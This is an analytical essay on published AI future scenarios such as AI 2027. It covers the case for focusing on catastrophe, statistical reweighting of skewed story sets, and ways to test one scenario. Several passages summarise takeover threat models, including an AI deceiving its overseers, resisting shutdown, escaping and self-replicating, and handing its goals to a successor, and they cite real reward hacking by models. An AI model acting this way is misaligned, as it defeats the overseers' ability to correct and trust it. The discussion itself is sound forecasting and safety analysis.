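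Few quiet forecasts give dates, but *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) does. Its author, who wrote it because *AI 2027* seemed "way off", predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The attack on Hugging Face already makes the first prediction doubtful. The second will be wrong if METR's estimate is right, although people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

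The dramatic scenarios have not clearly been less accurate about technical progress than the quiet ones. They have been less accurate about politics, because neither the divided internet nor China's sudden mobilisation has happened.

### Why the endings remain untested

Most of the events so far belong to many different plots. How much an event should change a reader's mind depends on how much likelier it is in one kind of future than in another:

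odds after = odds before × (chance of the event in a dramatic future ÷ chance in a gradual one)

Suppose a reader gives a dramatic future a 20% chance. If a serious break-in by AI agents has a 60% chance of happening in a dramatic future and a 40% chance in a gradual one, where careless testing also causes accidents, then seeing one should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%. If an AI that can run a whole research company has a 50% chance of existing by some date in a dramatic future and a 2% chance in a gradual one, then seeing it by that date should raise the estimate from 20% to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but nothing observed by late 2026 separates the two kinds of future as sharply as such an AI would.

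Kokotajlo's earlier success with *What 2026 looks like* doesn't show that *AI 2027* will also prove right. He told Collier that the earlier scenario covered the steps from systems that predict text to chatbots and agents, while *AI 2027* adds several larger changes, including the intelligence explosion, and is probably harder to get right. The extinction in the race ending of *AI 2027* is set in 2030, and the slow loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* has no date.

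It may also never become clear whether some of the nearer predictions came true. A version of the group's forecasting model that matches the pace of *AI 2027* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. But METR warned in May that its tests become unreliable for task lengths above 16 hours.

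## Whether writing mostly about extreme outcomes is justified

Nobody can yet check how the dramatic scenarios turn out, but writers can justify focusing on catastrophe, even if it is unlikely, by arguing that some futures deserve more attention than their probability alone would give them. Herman Kahn, the strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, made this argument about nuclear war in the early 1960s.

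### The case for concentrating on extremes

An extreme outcome may be impossible to reverse. A school that regrets buying an AI tutor can cancel the contract and choose better next time. Human extinction, or perhaps a permanent dictatorship, would leave no chance to correct the mistake, so a warning is useful only if it comes beforehand. Even a small risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe amounts to about 63% over a century.

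In 1960, Kahn published a book on how to prevent a thermonuclear war and how to cope with one, and many critics thought it immoral to write about the subject at all. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) compares these critics to Victorians who refused to discuss forced prostitution. Kahn claimed that the Victorians' silence helped it continue in England for years after it had mostly ended on the Continent, because girls who had never heard of the danger were easier to trap. He also thought that voters should understand the choices their lives depended on. When critics called his tone callous, he replied that nobody expects a surgery textbook to describe a tumour as "particularly deplorable".

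Kahn conceded that it is often better not to think about something bad if thinking about it won't improve it. His defence therefore covers an AI scenario only if readers can do something about the danger it describes.

Other professions routinely plan for the worst. The online essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* cites cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works against constant spying also works against occasional spying, and the reverse isn't true.

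Worst-case assumptions also make sense when an opponent is looking for weaknesses. If ten people check the plans of a hostile and very capable AI, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, however rare such plans are. Training is different because it isn't designed to produce a hostile AI. If half of the AIs it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about 50%. A story in which an AI defeats every safeguard may therefore be a reasonable account of how a hostile AI would behave, but it isn't evidence of how likely anyone is to build one.

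The essay also explains why someone who expects a good outcome might still work on bad ones. Suppose that P, the chance that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research advances. Then

gain in P from a little extra research is proportional to P × (1 − P)

This product is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same research achieves about 25 times as much at 50%. Researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore prepare for a world in which the problem is harder than they expect, while those who think it almost certain should look for worlds in which the problem is easier. If the same is true of writing, optimists should write warnings and pessimists should write about how catastrophe could be avoided, unless a warning could itself prevent it, as Yudkowsky and Soares presumably hope.

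### The tenth story about the same disaster

Kahn is a better precedent for writing about many kinds of catastrophe than for writing repeatedly about one. He warned that people who assume the worst is inevitable become defeatist and prepare badly. In a *Closed System* review of the book that contains Kahn's defence, Shuttleworth explains that Kahn mainly wanted to argue against picturing nuclear war only as a "spasm", in which both sides fire everything at once. In his earlier book, quoted in a Hoover Institution article, Kahn wrote that "disasters come in very different sizes".

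A new story about a familiar disaster may still help, but probably less than the first one did. An invented example shows how much this could matter. A tail future has a probability of 5% and would cause a loss of 100. An ordinary future has a probability of 60% and would cause a loss of 5. The first scenario about either future helps people prevent 2% of its expected loss, the second helps them prevent another 1%, and the nth another 2%/n:

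value of the nth scenario = probability × loss × 2% ÷ n

The first tail scenario is worth 0.05 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.10, and the first ordinary one is worth 0.6 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.06. A writer who could publish only one should choose the tail scenario. But the tenth tail scenario is worth only 0.01. If nine already exist and nobody has described the ordinary future, an ordinary scenario is worth six times as much as another tail scenario.

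The answer depends on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Tenth tail scenario | First ordinary scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Tail loss is 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Tail probability is 35% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| The first ordinary scenario prevents only 0.2%, because people would correct most of the harm anyway | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Every tail scenario is as useful as the first | 0.10 | 0.06 |

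In each of the last four rows, the tenth tail scenario is worth more. The original answer would reverse only if the tail loss alone rose above 600 or the tail probability alone rose above 30%. The last row could describe ten stories that reach disaster in very different ways, since readers would learn something new from each.

With the original numbers, someone who could commission 16 scenarios would do best with ten about the tail and six about the ordinary future. The example therefore supports writing mostly about a future with a probability of 5%, but not leaving out ordinary futures altogether.

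More detail can also make a scenario misleading. The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) notes that Kahn divided the path to all-out war into 44 steps, and criticises such work for relying heavily on leaders making rational choices, which they might stop doing once a nuclear war began. A hostile review in The New York Review of Books complained that Kahn had moved from thinking about nuclear war to working out how to wage one. Both criticisms suggest that a writer can become too comfortable with an extreme plot, though neither shows that Kahn should have kept quiet.

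### When a defence against one future makes another worse

So far, the example assumes that an extra scenario can't do harm. But suppose the tenth tail scenario also leads a government to adopt a policy that raises the ordinary future's expected loss by 0.5%. That increase is 0.015, which is more than the 0.01 the scenario was worth.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, think policymakers already face this problem. Their main example is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. If superintelligence is coming, governments might find it easier to watch a few developers than thousands. If AI is a more ordinary technology, the same policy concentrates power and makes many products depend on the same few models. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could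 then exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Making AI widely available could help defenders in an ordinary future but make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between these policies would work. They recommend resilience instead, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the possible measures by whether they would help in every future:

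- Some protect society in general, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets.
- Others build the knowledge and skills that a government needs, such as research on AI risks and technical expertise in the civil service.
- Early warning systems, reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not AI became superintelligent.
- Competition and openly available models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

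They hope that people with very different expectations can agree on everything except the last group. Even there, they would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan add that limiting access may gain only a few months, because openly available models follow closely behind the best ones. Nuclear nonproliferation was easier in this respect because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They also concede that the change won't be smooth by default, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they admit the American government is bad at organising.

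Someone who expects a fast takeoff could reply that no amount of software security would stop a hostile superintelligence. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, but it doesn't count for much against early warnings or whistleblower protection, which also matter in *AI 2027*. Support for resilience also doesn't depend on expecting slow change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. RAND suggests that countries that manage AI risks well could eventually outperform those that develop advanced AI first.

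### Slow harms and missing middles

The case for writing mostly about extreme outcomes is weaker if ordinary-looking futures are also hard to reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of human influence that might be permanent, so it belongs with the extreme outcomes even though it involves no single disaster.

Smaller harms can also change the risk of larger ones. Convergence Analysis gives the example of AI-generated misinformation, which wouldn't destroy humanity but could leave society less able to respond to a threat that might. An accident could lower that risk if it frightened governments into acting. A writer who covers only catastrophes may therefore miss some of what causes or prevents them.

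Many discussions of AI risk also present a choice between extinction and utopia. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes this as a forecast with two peaks, one where the future has almost no value and one where it has nearly all the value it could have. The essay puts much more probability in between, on a world that remains a compromise between many groups. That forecast leads to priorities that would not seem urgent to someone who had read only about the two peaks, such as building AI advisers that don't flatter their users and treating AI systems fairly if they may have interests of their own.

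In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding objects to the same choice because humans who keep control of AI could use that control to cause enormous suffering, though people often assume the future would then be good. Vinding cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% chance that human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI would. This argument supports writing about a wider variety of terrible futures, but it gives no reason to write about ordinary ones more often.

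### How to study rare cases without overestimating them

Statisticians have a method for giving rare events extra attention without treating them as common. It is called importance sampling, and Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces its use back to calculations about nuclear shielding in 1950. A researcher deliberately draws important cases more often than they really occur, then corrects for this by giving each case a weight:

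weight = true probability ÷ sampling rate

A case that is twice as likely to appear in the sample as in reality counts half as much.

The method works well on the invented futures. Suppose the remaining 35% of probability belongs to futures with no loss. The true expected loss is then 0.05 × 100 + 0.6 × 5 = 8. A researcher who drew 16 futures at their true rates would have a 44% chance of drawing no tail future at all, and would then underestimate the loss. Drawing ten tail futures and six ordinary ones avoids this:

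| | Tail future | Ordinary future |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 5% | 60% |
| Sampling rate | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Weight | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Loss × weight | 8 | 8 |

With the weights, the average is 8. Without them, it is (10 × 100 + 6 × 5) ÷ 16, or about 64, which is eight times too high. The sample is the same, so the error comes from dropping the weights. Christiano's comment that he thought catastrophe less likely than not gave a rough weight for *What failure looks like*.

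People may also focus on extreme outcomes when they imagine the future. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), consider someone who decides whether to play Russian roulette by imagining possible results at their true frequency. That person would have to imagine 51 games to be 99.99% sure of including a fatal one. To have an even chance of including a one-in-a-million disaster, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes. People don't have time to imagine that many, so it makes sense to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. However, the researchers also found that people overestimate how often extreme events happen, so any correction people make is incomplete.

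Even careful weighting has limits. In one of Hesterberg's examples, concentrating the sample on one tail of a bell curve made the estimate of that tail's probability 37 times less variable than under ordinary sampling, but made the estimate of the overall average 1,433 times more variable. A collection that is excellent for studying catastrophe can therefore be very poor for learning about typical futures. Hesterberg's remedy is to draw some cases at their true rates. If a fifth of the sample is drawn this way, no case needs a weight above 5. Weights also can't restore futures that never appear in the sample, like the harmless 35% in the earlier example.

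### What people disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about probabilities. Two people who agree about everything else will choose different scenarios if one gives the extreme future a 5% chance and the other gives it 35%. They may also disagree about how often people could reverse a slow decline, or how much a warning would help. Evidence could settle some of this. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is zero. They distrust present estimates because forecasters lack both the record of similar events that car insurers have and the precise model that poker players have. Records of AI accidents are a biased guide because the best-known database takes its cases from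 the news.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Some people think extinction is vastly worse than any other disaster because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If they put the tail loss at a million instead of 100, even the thousandth tail scenario would be worth more than the first ordinary one. Someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering might prefer a story about a cruel government to either. People also differ on how far a state may restrict freedom because of a danger that many citizens reasonably doubt, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone knows how to quantify that loss of freedom.

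The rest of the disagreement is about what the stories are for. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to work on cases where they do. A critic who calls AI scenarios unrepresentative is usually talking about what to believe, while an author who replies that the danger is too important to ignore is talking about what to work on. Both can be right about the same set of stories. In the invented example, ten catastrophes and six ordinary futures would be a sensible collection for a government planning its defences, but a reader who took it as a forecast would think catastrophe more than twelve times as likely as it is.

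## Attempts to widen the range of published AI futures

Few stories give a dated account of an ordinary AI future, so a government that wanted some to go with its catastrophe scenarios would have trouble finding them. Several organisations have tried to fill such gaps by running contests or workshops, building sets of scenarios from a list of uncertainties, or asking people outside the field to write stories. The results depend heavily on the instructions the organisations give.

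### Contests and workshops

In 2021, AI Impacts held a workshop on "vignettes", or short histories of the future. Participants tried to describe the most realistic path they could think of and commented on each other's drafts. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the workshop. The instructions favoured no particular ending, so the mix of futures depended on who came and what they already believed.

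The Future of Life Institute gave much stricter instructions for its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Each entrant had to invent a plausible and hopeful world, though not necessarily a probable one. The world had to be set in 2045, after artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, with no major war or other global catastrophe along the way. Entrants also had to supply a timeline from 2022 and stories about daily life.

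The institute received about 150 entries and chose 20 finalists, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. One finalist drew a comic about a society that picks its government by lot and uses AI to talk to animals. The same post describes an entry by a Kenyan team, in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions. Few African scenarios have reached English-speaking readers, so this was a gain. But the contest's premises excluded both disaster and stalled AI progress, so nobody could submit a scenario like Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle.

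The Future of Life Institute has also rewarded frightening work. Judges of its later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, looked for entries that effectively conveyed the risks of superintelligence.

The Protopian Prize, a fiction contest that began in 2026, comes closest to asking for ordinary futures. Its *Write the story of humanity's future* defines a protopian future as one that improves through continuous small steps and is neither flawless nor catastrophic, so a story of slow decline would not qualify. One of the contest's two categories is for stories about public AI.

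The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*. The project's *About Us* page lists three earlier texts that would have been good enough: Clymer's takeover story, Laine's *A History of the Future*, and *AI and Leviathan*, Samuel Hammond's essay series about how AI could weaken governments. Only Clymer's ends in an AI takeover, so a scenario without one could presumably have won.

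Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor, and his group doesn't seem to have announced a winner. No 2025 blog post title in the AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* mentions one, though the group may have paid someone without publicising it.

Alternatives by other writers change the plot of *AI 2027* but keep its pace. In Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), AI systems that copy themselves without human control start to spread in mid-2026 and number about a million by early 2027. An engineered pandemic follows in August. Agent-4 escapes in October, and the United States and China respond by building a trustworthy superintelligence together. In the end, the escaped AI's successor negotiates for territory in space. International cooperation plays a much larger part than in the original, but the story is at least as dramatic.

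The AI Futures Project also mentors new writers through MATS, a research training programme, and suggests that they write scenarios that branch off *AI 2027*. In one branch, written by a MATS fellow, Agent-4 fights back when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. A branch is easier to write than a new world, but it inherits the original's companies, countries and speed. The project's offer to bet against sceptics had the same problem. In its post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the team complained that most of the proposed bets came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028.

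In a funding proposal, the AI Futures Project gave a 25–50% chance that it would prioritize writing new endings to its scenario. It particularly wanted one with a later date, to show that it wasn't confident about 2027. *AI 2040* has a later date, but only because governments in that story delay superintelligence.

### Scenarios built from a list of uncertainties

Authors who start with a story can overlook slow progress more easily than those who start by listing what might vary. The Centre for Future Generations considered 25 factors and turned nine of them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions would sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. In 256 of them AI never speeds up AI research that much, so the team could exclude slow futures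 only by deliberately removing all 256.

When authors choose their scenarios independently, they may all leave out slow progress by chance. If each of five authors had a 90% chance of choosing fast progress, there would be a 59% chance that none of them wrote about slow progress.

The team deleted many combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an all-out US–China race without automated AI research because it thought governments probably wouldn't see AI as urgent enough. It also excluded the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse mattered more for policy. Each rule removes a quarter of the combinations, and together they leave 288. The open-model rule selects futures by importance, which suits a planning exercise, but the team decided not to give its scenarios probabilities,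 so readers can't correct for that selection.

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* kept a slow-progress scenario, called Plateau, when it cut others, and gives it two endings. In A Bright Winter, an enormous training run disappoints investors in 2027 and AI companies' shares collapse, but existing tools keep spreading. Doctors learn to check an AI's recommendations, and by 2029 people see AI as an ordinary tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective then breaks the model's safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online.

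The British government's set has a similar pair. The Government Office for Science gives both Slow Burn and Open Frontier the lowest score for AI ability, but their outcomes differ:

| Set | Calmer future with slow progress | More troubled future with slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | A Bright Winter: people have time to adapt | Decentralised Mayhem: widespread hacking |
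| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn: defences contain most harms | Open Frontier: widespread malicious use |

In both troubled versions, the harm comes largely from powerful models that anyone can download. A set of scenarios could therefore include slow progress and still lack an ordinary future.

The British team also had to correct its set for balance, so its 2026 update added Augmented Growth, a scenario in which AI keeps improving but humans still supervise most tasks. Many new jobs appear, the economy booms, and allied countries agree on safety standards. Of the scenarios in both sets, this is the closest to the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although the change happens much faster than they predict.

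The choice of axes leaves other gaps. The British team scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, but even the lowest score for adoption means widespread use. Its scenarios also exclude new action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. This makes an ordinary future harder to describe, because one of the most important institutions takes no new action.

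The Centre for Future Generations considered asking whether more than a billion people would use AI every week and whether it would cause mass unemployment. It dropped both questions because it thought the answers depended mostly on what AI could do. Like the British team, it therefore has no scenario in which AI is very capable but people are slow to adopt it. Its calmest scenario depends on AI progress levelling off by late 2026, and could soon be out of date because Epoch AI has since found strong evidence of acceleration.

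Outside reviewers can make a set of scenarios less dramatic. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to war. After expert reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously, it added an ending in which the rivalry continues without war. However, the reviewers were already familiar with the best-known scenarios. They included Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who ran the Canadian exercise.

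### Stories by people outside the field

For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos collected short scenarios from a wider range of people. The 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote about the harm that generative AI might do to the news, and the researchers sorted the results into a list of 50 harms.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, studied three harms from that list further: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media. People without technical expertise had rated all three among the five most severe. None of them requires superintelligence or a contest between two countries, and they are very different from the extinction and loss of control in the academic papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed.

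This contrast doesn't show that ordinary people are unconcerned about extinction. The researchers had asked about the news, where an AI takeover is an unlikely subject, while Bareis's team had searched for papers about catastrophe. The request for harms also ruled out stories in which AI improved journalism. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), by Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, let 106 Americans write about either desirable or undesirable effects of personal chatbots, and they described both.

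Barnett and colleagues used citizens mainly to judge scenarios written by GPT-4 and to suggest remedies for the harms described. The scenarios were about 340 words long and set in the United States about five years ahead. Participants rated how severe and plausible the harms were, and their remedies included 31 for political manipulation. They strongly supported making news publishers disclose their use of AI, which the researchers thought would be cheap. They also tended to favour legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, but at least one of the researchers judged this unworkable. Few famous scenarios cover in such detail what schools, publishers and social media companies could do.

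A language model can write thousands of scenarios at little cost, so researchers could do this kind of work on a much larger scale. But the scenarios will still be about harm if that is what researchers request.

Younger or more international authors don't necessarily write less dramatic stories either. "The Interviewee, the Email, and the Three-Hour War", by Jord Nguyen from Vietnam, won first prize for a novel in Youth4Disarmament's *Sci-Fi Futures Youth Challenge*. Nguyen calls the story one of many ways people could make AI go wrong. The contest was about disarmament, so a war was a natural choice.

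### Starting from a wanted future

In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of hopeful scenarios that run to 2035. In one, people get most of the benefits of AI from specialised tools and don't build artificial general intelligence. In the other, many separate groups develop technology and emphasise defence against attacks. The institute chose these directions because people often mention them but seldom work them out in detail.

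*Two new AI futures mapped out* names Buterin as a contributor, so the defensive scenario supplies some of the detail that a LessWrong commenter had challenged him to provide. The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about important milestones, though it doesn't present either scenario as a prediction. The forecasts give readers a rough idea of how likely parts of each scenario are, which the British and European sets don't offer.

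Backcasting, which Vicsek and Pinter recommended to close the imagination gap, is a more systematic way to write hopeful futures. John Robinson named the method in 1982 in work on energy policy. The writer describes a desired future, then works backward to the present, asking at each step what would have to happen just before it.

Suppose the goal is that by 2040 every public hospital uses AI to help with diagnosis, and a doctor who can recognise its mistakes checks each result. An invented chain might look like this:

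- By 2038, hospitals need enough doctors with the right training.
- For that, medical schools must start teaching the subject by 2032.
- The schools need an agreed curriculum by 2030.
- To write it, they need good records of how AI diagnoses go wrong, which hospitals must begin to collect in 2027.

Backcasting can uncover slow institutional work that ordinary storytelling leaves out, such as hospital record-keeping, which a writer working forwards from 2026 would probably not choose as an opening scene. It also supplies the explanations that were missing from many of the Swiss students' hopeful futures.

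Working backwards from a wanted future shows what that future would require, not whether it will happen. If each step in a four-step plan had a 70% chance of happening on time once the earlier ones had, the whole plan would have a 24% chance. People who start from a future they want are also unlikely to choose gradual decline or mediocre AI. A writer could work backwards from those endings too, but readers would need to know that the results were warnings.

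### More scenarios, more kinds, more readers

These attempts have increased the number of scenarios, with about 150 from the worldbuilding contest alone. They have also added some neglected kinds, mostly hopeful futures and ones in which AI progress slows. They have produced far fewer stories of gradual decline, or of powerful AI that hospitals and courts take decades to adopt.

There is little sign that these attempts have changed what most people read. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier scenarios and still regularly ask for them. Those readers are few but influential, though the office doesn't say which scenarios they use. A department with time for only one scenario could easily pick Take-Off.

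Reaching even a small group of officials takes money. In Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a team seeking funds warned that it might have to choose between a dashboard that made its scenarios credible and regular contact with the people meant to use them. Keep The Future Human, a campaign against building superhuman AI, required entrants in its creative contest to submit a plan for distributing their work and to publish the work in the two days before the results.

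The invented shelf at the start of this report shows why readership matters. Its 10 dramatic texts had 400 readers each, while the other 8 had 100 each.

| Change | Readings of dramatic texts | Readings of other texts | Dramatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Twice as many other texts | 4,000 | 1,600 | 71% |
| Same texts, but 400 readers for each | 4,000 | 3,200 | 56% |

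Authors would have to write 24 more undramatic texts, each with 100 new readers, to reach 56% through writing alone. Giving the existing eight the same audience as the dramatic ones would also reach 56%.

The AI Futures Project's prize for an alternative scenario was $2,500, while 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on its video about *AI 2027*. A video about *A Bright Winter* with a similar budget would test whether an ordinary future can hold a large audience's attention.

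## How to learn from a skewed set of scenarios

The number of stories about a future is weak evidence of how likely that future is, because selection can make an unlikely kind of future the subject of most stories. But stories also contain claims about causes, and a reader can test those against evidence, however many other stories repeat them. In *AI 2027*, for example, the trouble starts because training rewards AI systems for appearing to succeed. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention a real case that came to light after they wrote that part. OpenAI researchers found that models had cheated to get higher scores, and caught them partly because the models wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning.

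### From the shelf back to the probability

The selection formula also works backwards. Suppose 9 of the 10 scenarios that someone has read are dramatic, so the odds on the shelf are 9 to 1. Then

underlying odds = odds on the shelf ÷ selection ratio

With a selection ratio of 20, the underlying odds are 0.45 to 1, which is a share of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%.

| Selection ratio | Underlying share of dramatic futures |
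|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 90% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 8% |

Nobody has measured the real ratio, so the table shows only how much the answer depends on it. The same ten texts are compatible with dramatic futures being very likely or quite rare. If someone expects a dramatic future because almost everything they have read describes one, they are in effect assuming a ratio of 1.

Writers also copy one another's stories. If six of the nine dramatic texts were variations on *AI 2027*, it might be fairer to count those six as one. Dramatic texts would then outnumber the others 4 to 1, and a ratio of 20 would give 17% instead of 31%.

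More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that, other things being equal, authors write more often about likelier futures, which they can do only if they know something about what is likely. If their guesses had no connection with reality, the scenarios would contain no information about probability for any ratio to recover.

### Six questions for one scenario

A reader can learn more by examining a single scenario closely:

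1. What is the scenario for?
2. Which steps does its ending depend on?
3. What probabilities do the authors give outside the story?
4. What delay or third party did they leave out?
5. What is the dullest plausible way for the story to continue?
6. What observation would distinguish the dull version from the original?

The leaked memo and committee vote in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, make a good passage to try this on.

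Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, so it is fair to ask how likely the vote is. But they consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. In a note just before the vote, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

A reader can find a scenario's necessary steps by removing each in turn and checking whether the ending still follows. The race ending of *AI 2027* hardly needs the leak, because OpenBrain's leaders already feared losing their lead and would probably have kept using Agent-4 even if nothing had leaked. Alexander's one-paragraph summary on Astral Codex Ten covers the research speed-up, the theft by China and the arms race, but mentions neither the leak nor the vote. The ending does depend on the conditions that make the vote matter, which are very fast research, a close rival, and an AI that can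 pass its own goals to a successor. The evidence against Agent-4 also has to stay ambiguous, and it does so partly because the tools for detecting deceptive thoughts give false alarms.

Readers can easily overlook the successor because the vote is more dramatic. If people can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, it isn't obvious why Agent-4 could do so with its successor. When the host of AXRP raised this, Lifland replied that Agent-4 would put perhaps a thousand times as much effort into the problem as human researchers could. He added that an AI might find it easier to pass on goals it already has than people would to instil different ones, but he was unsure.

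**Outside probabilities.** The story takes nine months to get from automated coding to superintelligence, while Lifland's median for the same step in August 2026 was two years. A reader can use figures like this as rough weights, as in importance sampling, but shouldn't treat them as independent. In his review for MIRI, Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he would be much less worried about superintelligence if it arrived after 2030. If Kokotajlo is right, a reader who expects a later date should lower the probability of the ending as well as move the story back a few years.

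It is hard to believe that a committee would form and vote within a month, but this may not matter much. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* suggests imagining instead that the president privately consults nine people and follows the majority. The lack of strong American competitors matters more. Lifland thinks that if several companies had similar systems, people could probably use some of them to watch for rogue AIs. Harms expects that by August 2027 several AI systems will have lied to their operators or tried to escape, though he thinks only safety researchers would care. If he is right, the leaked memo would be one of many warnings.

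In a dull continuation, OpenBrain disputes the leaked memo, Congress holds hearings, and the White House orders a review. The company takes Agent-4 off safety research and network security but keeps using it for routine coding. Three months later, outside testers agree that something is wrong but disagree about what it is. OpenBrain retrains the system, finds a milder form of the same fault, and retrains it again, while a competitor reports similar trouble. By 2030, AI companies lose several months a year to such repairs, and customers mostly complain about the delays.

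This version also has weak points. At Agent-4's pace, a three-month review would mean forgoing more than 12 years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms, and DeepCent, only two months behind, could overtake OpenBrain in the meantime. The review is believable only if Agent-4 fails to sabotage it and either research is much slower or DeepCent is much further behind. The choice between the two versions therefore depends mainly on the speed of research and the size of the lead, and much less on how ten people would vote.

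In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of mastering their tasks, and a shortage of data also limits progress. Training rewards apparent success in *AI 2027* too, but the result there is a brilliant, deceptive AI rather than a mediocre one. A reader can accept that training has this flaw and still doubt that it leads to a takeover.

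One way to distinguish the future in *AI 2027* from a more optimistic one is to observe whether AIs still reason in readable text. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI stops doing so in spring 2027, which helps keep the evidence against Agent-4 ambiguous. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the systems that first automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A commenter on *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* thinks that models' written reasoning is still comprehensible but noticeably less so than a year earlier.

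A reader could also watch how long human researchers remain useful. In *AI 2027*, AI outperforms them at every part of AI research about five months after it automates coding. If people still chose most of the experiments two years after a real company had automated its coding, the dull version would look much more likely. To compare *AI 2027* with Plateau, a reader could check whether AI systems that do well on automatic tests also do well when experts examine their work.

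### Do these habits help?

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on readers of AI scenarios, but psychologists have tested some of its parts. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Asking people to be fair didn't stop them from favouring the study they agreed with. It worked better to tell them specifically to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study as highly if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

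Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that explaining any other plausible outcome, not just the exact opposite, made people less attached to the one they had explained first. An implausible alternative didn't help, so a dull continuation that ignores Agent-4's abilities would probably be useless.

Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten struggled, and then considered the real outcome more inevitable than those asked for two did. Readers who find ordinary AI futures hard to imagine could make the same mistake, so one or two dull continuations are probably enough.

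Breaking a forecast into parts has mixed effects. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) found that people gave longer and more realistic estimates of how long a task would take if they first listed its components. This is a reason to look for delays that a forecast leaves out. Listing the steps required for a scenario's ending can also protect a reader from the conjunction fallacy, as long as the reader remembers that one step may make the next more likely.

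Listing the different ways in which something could happen tends to push estimates up. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students what share of American deaths had various causes:

| | Asked as one category | Total when asked cause by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% |
| Sum | 90% | 126% |

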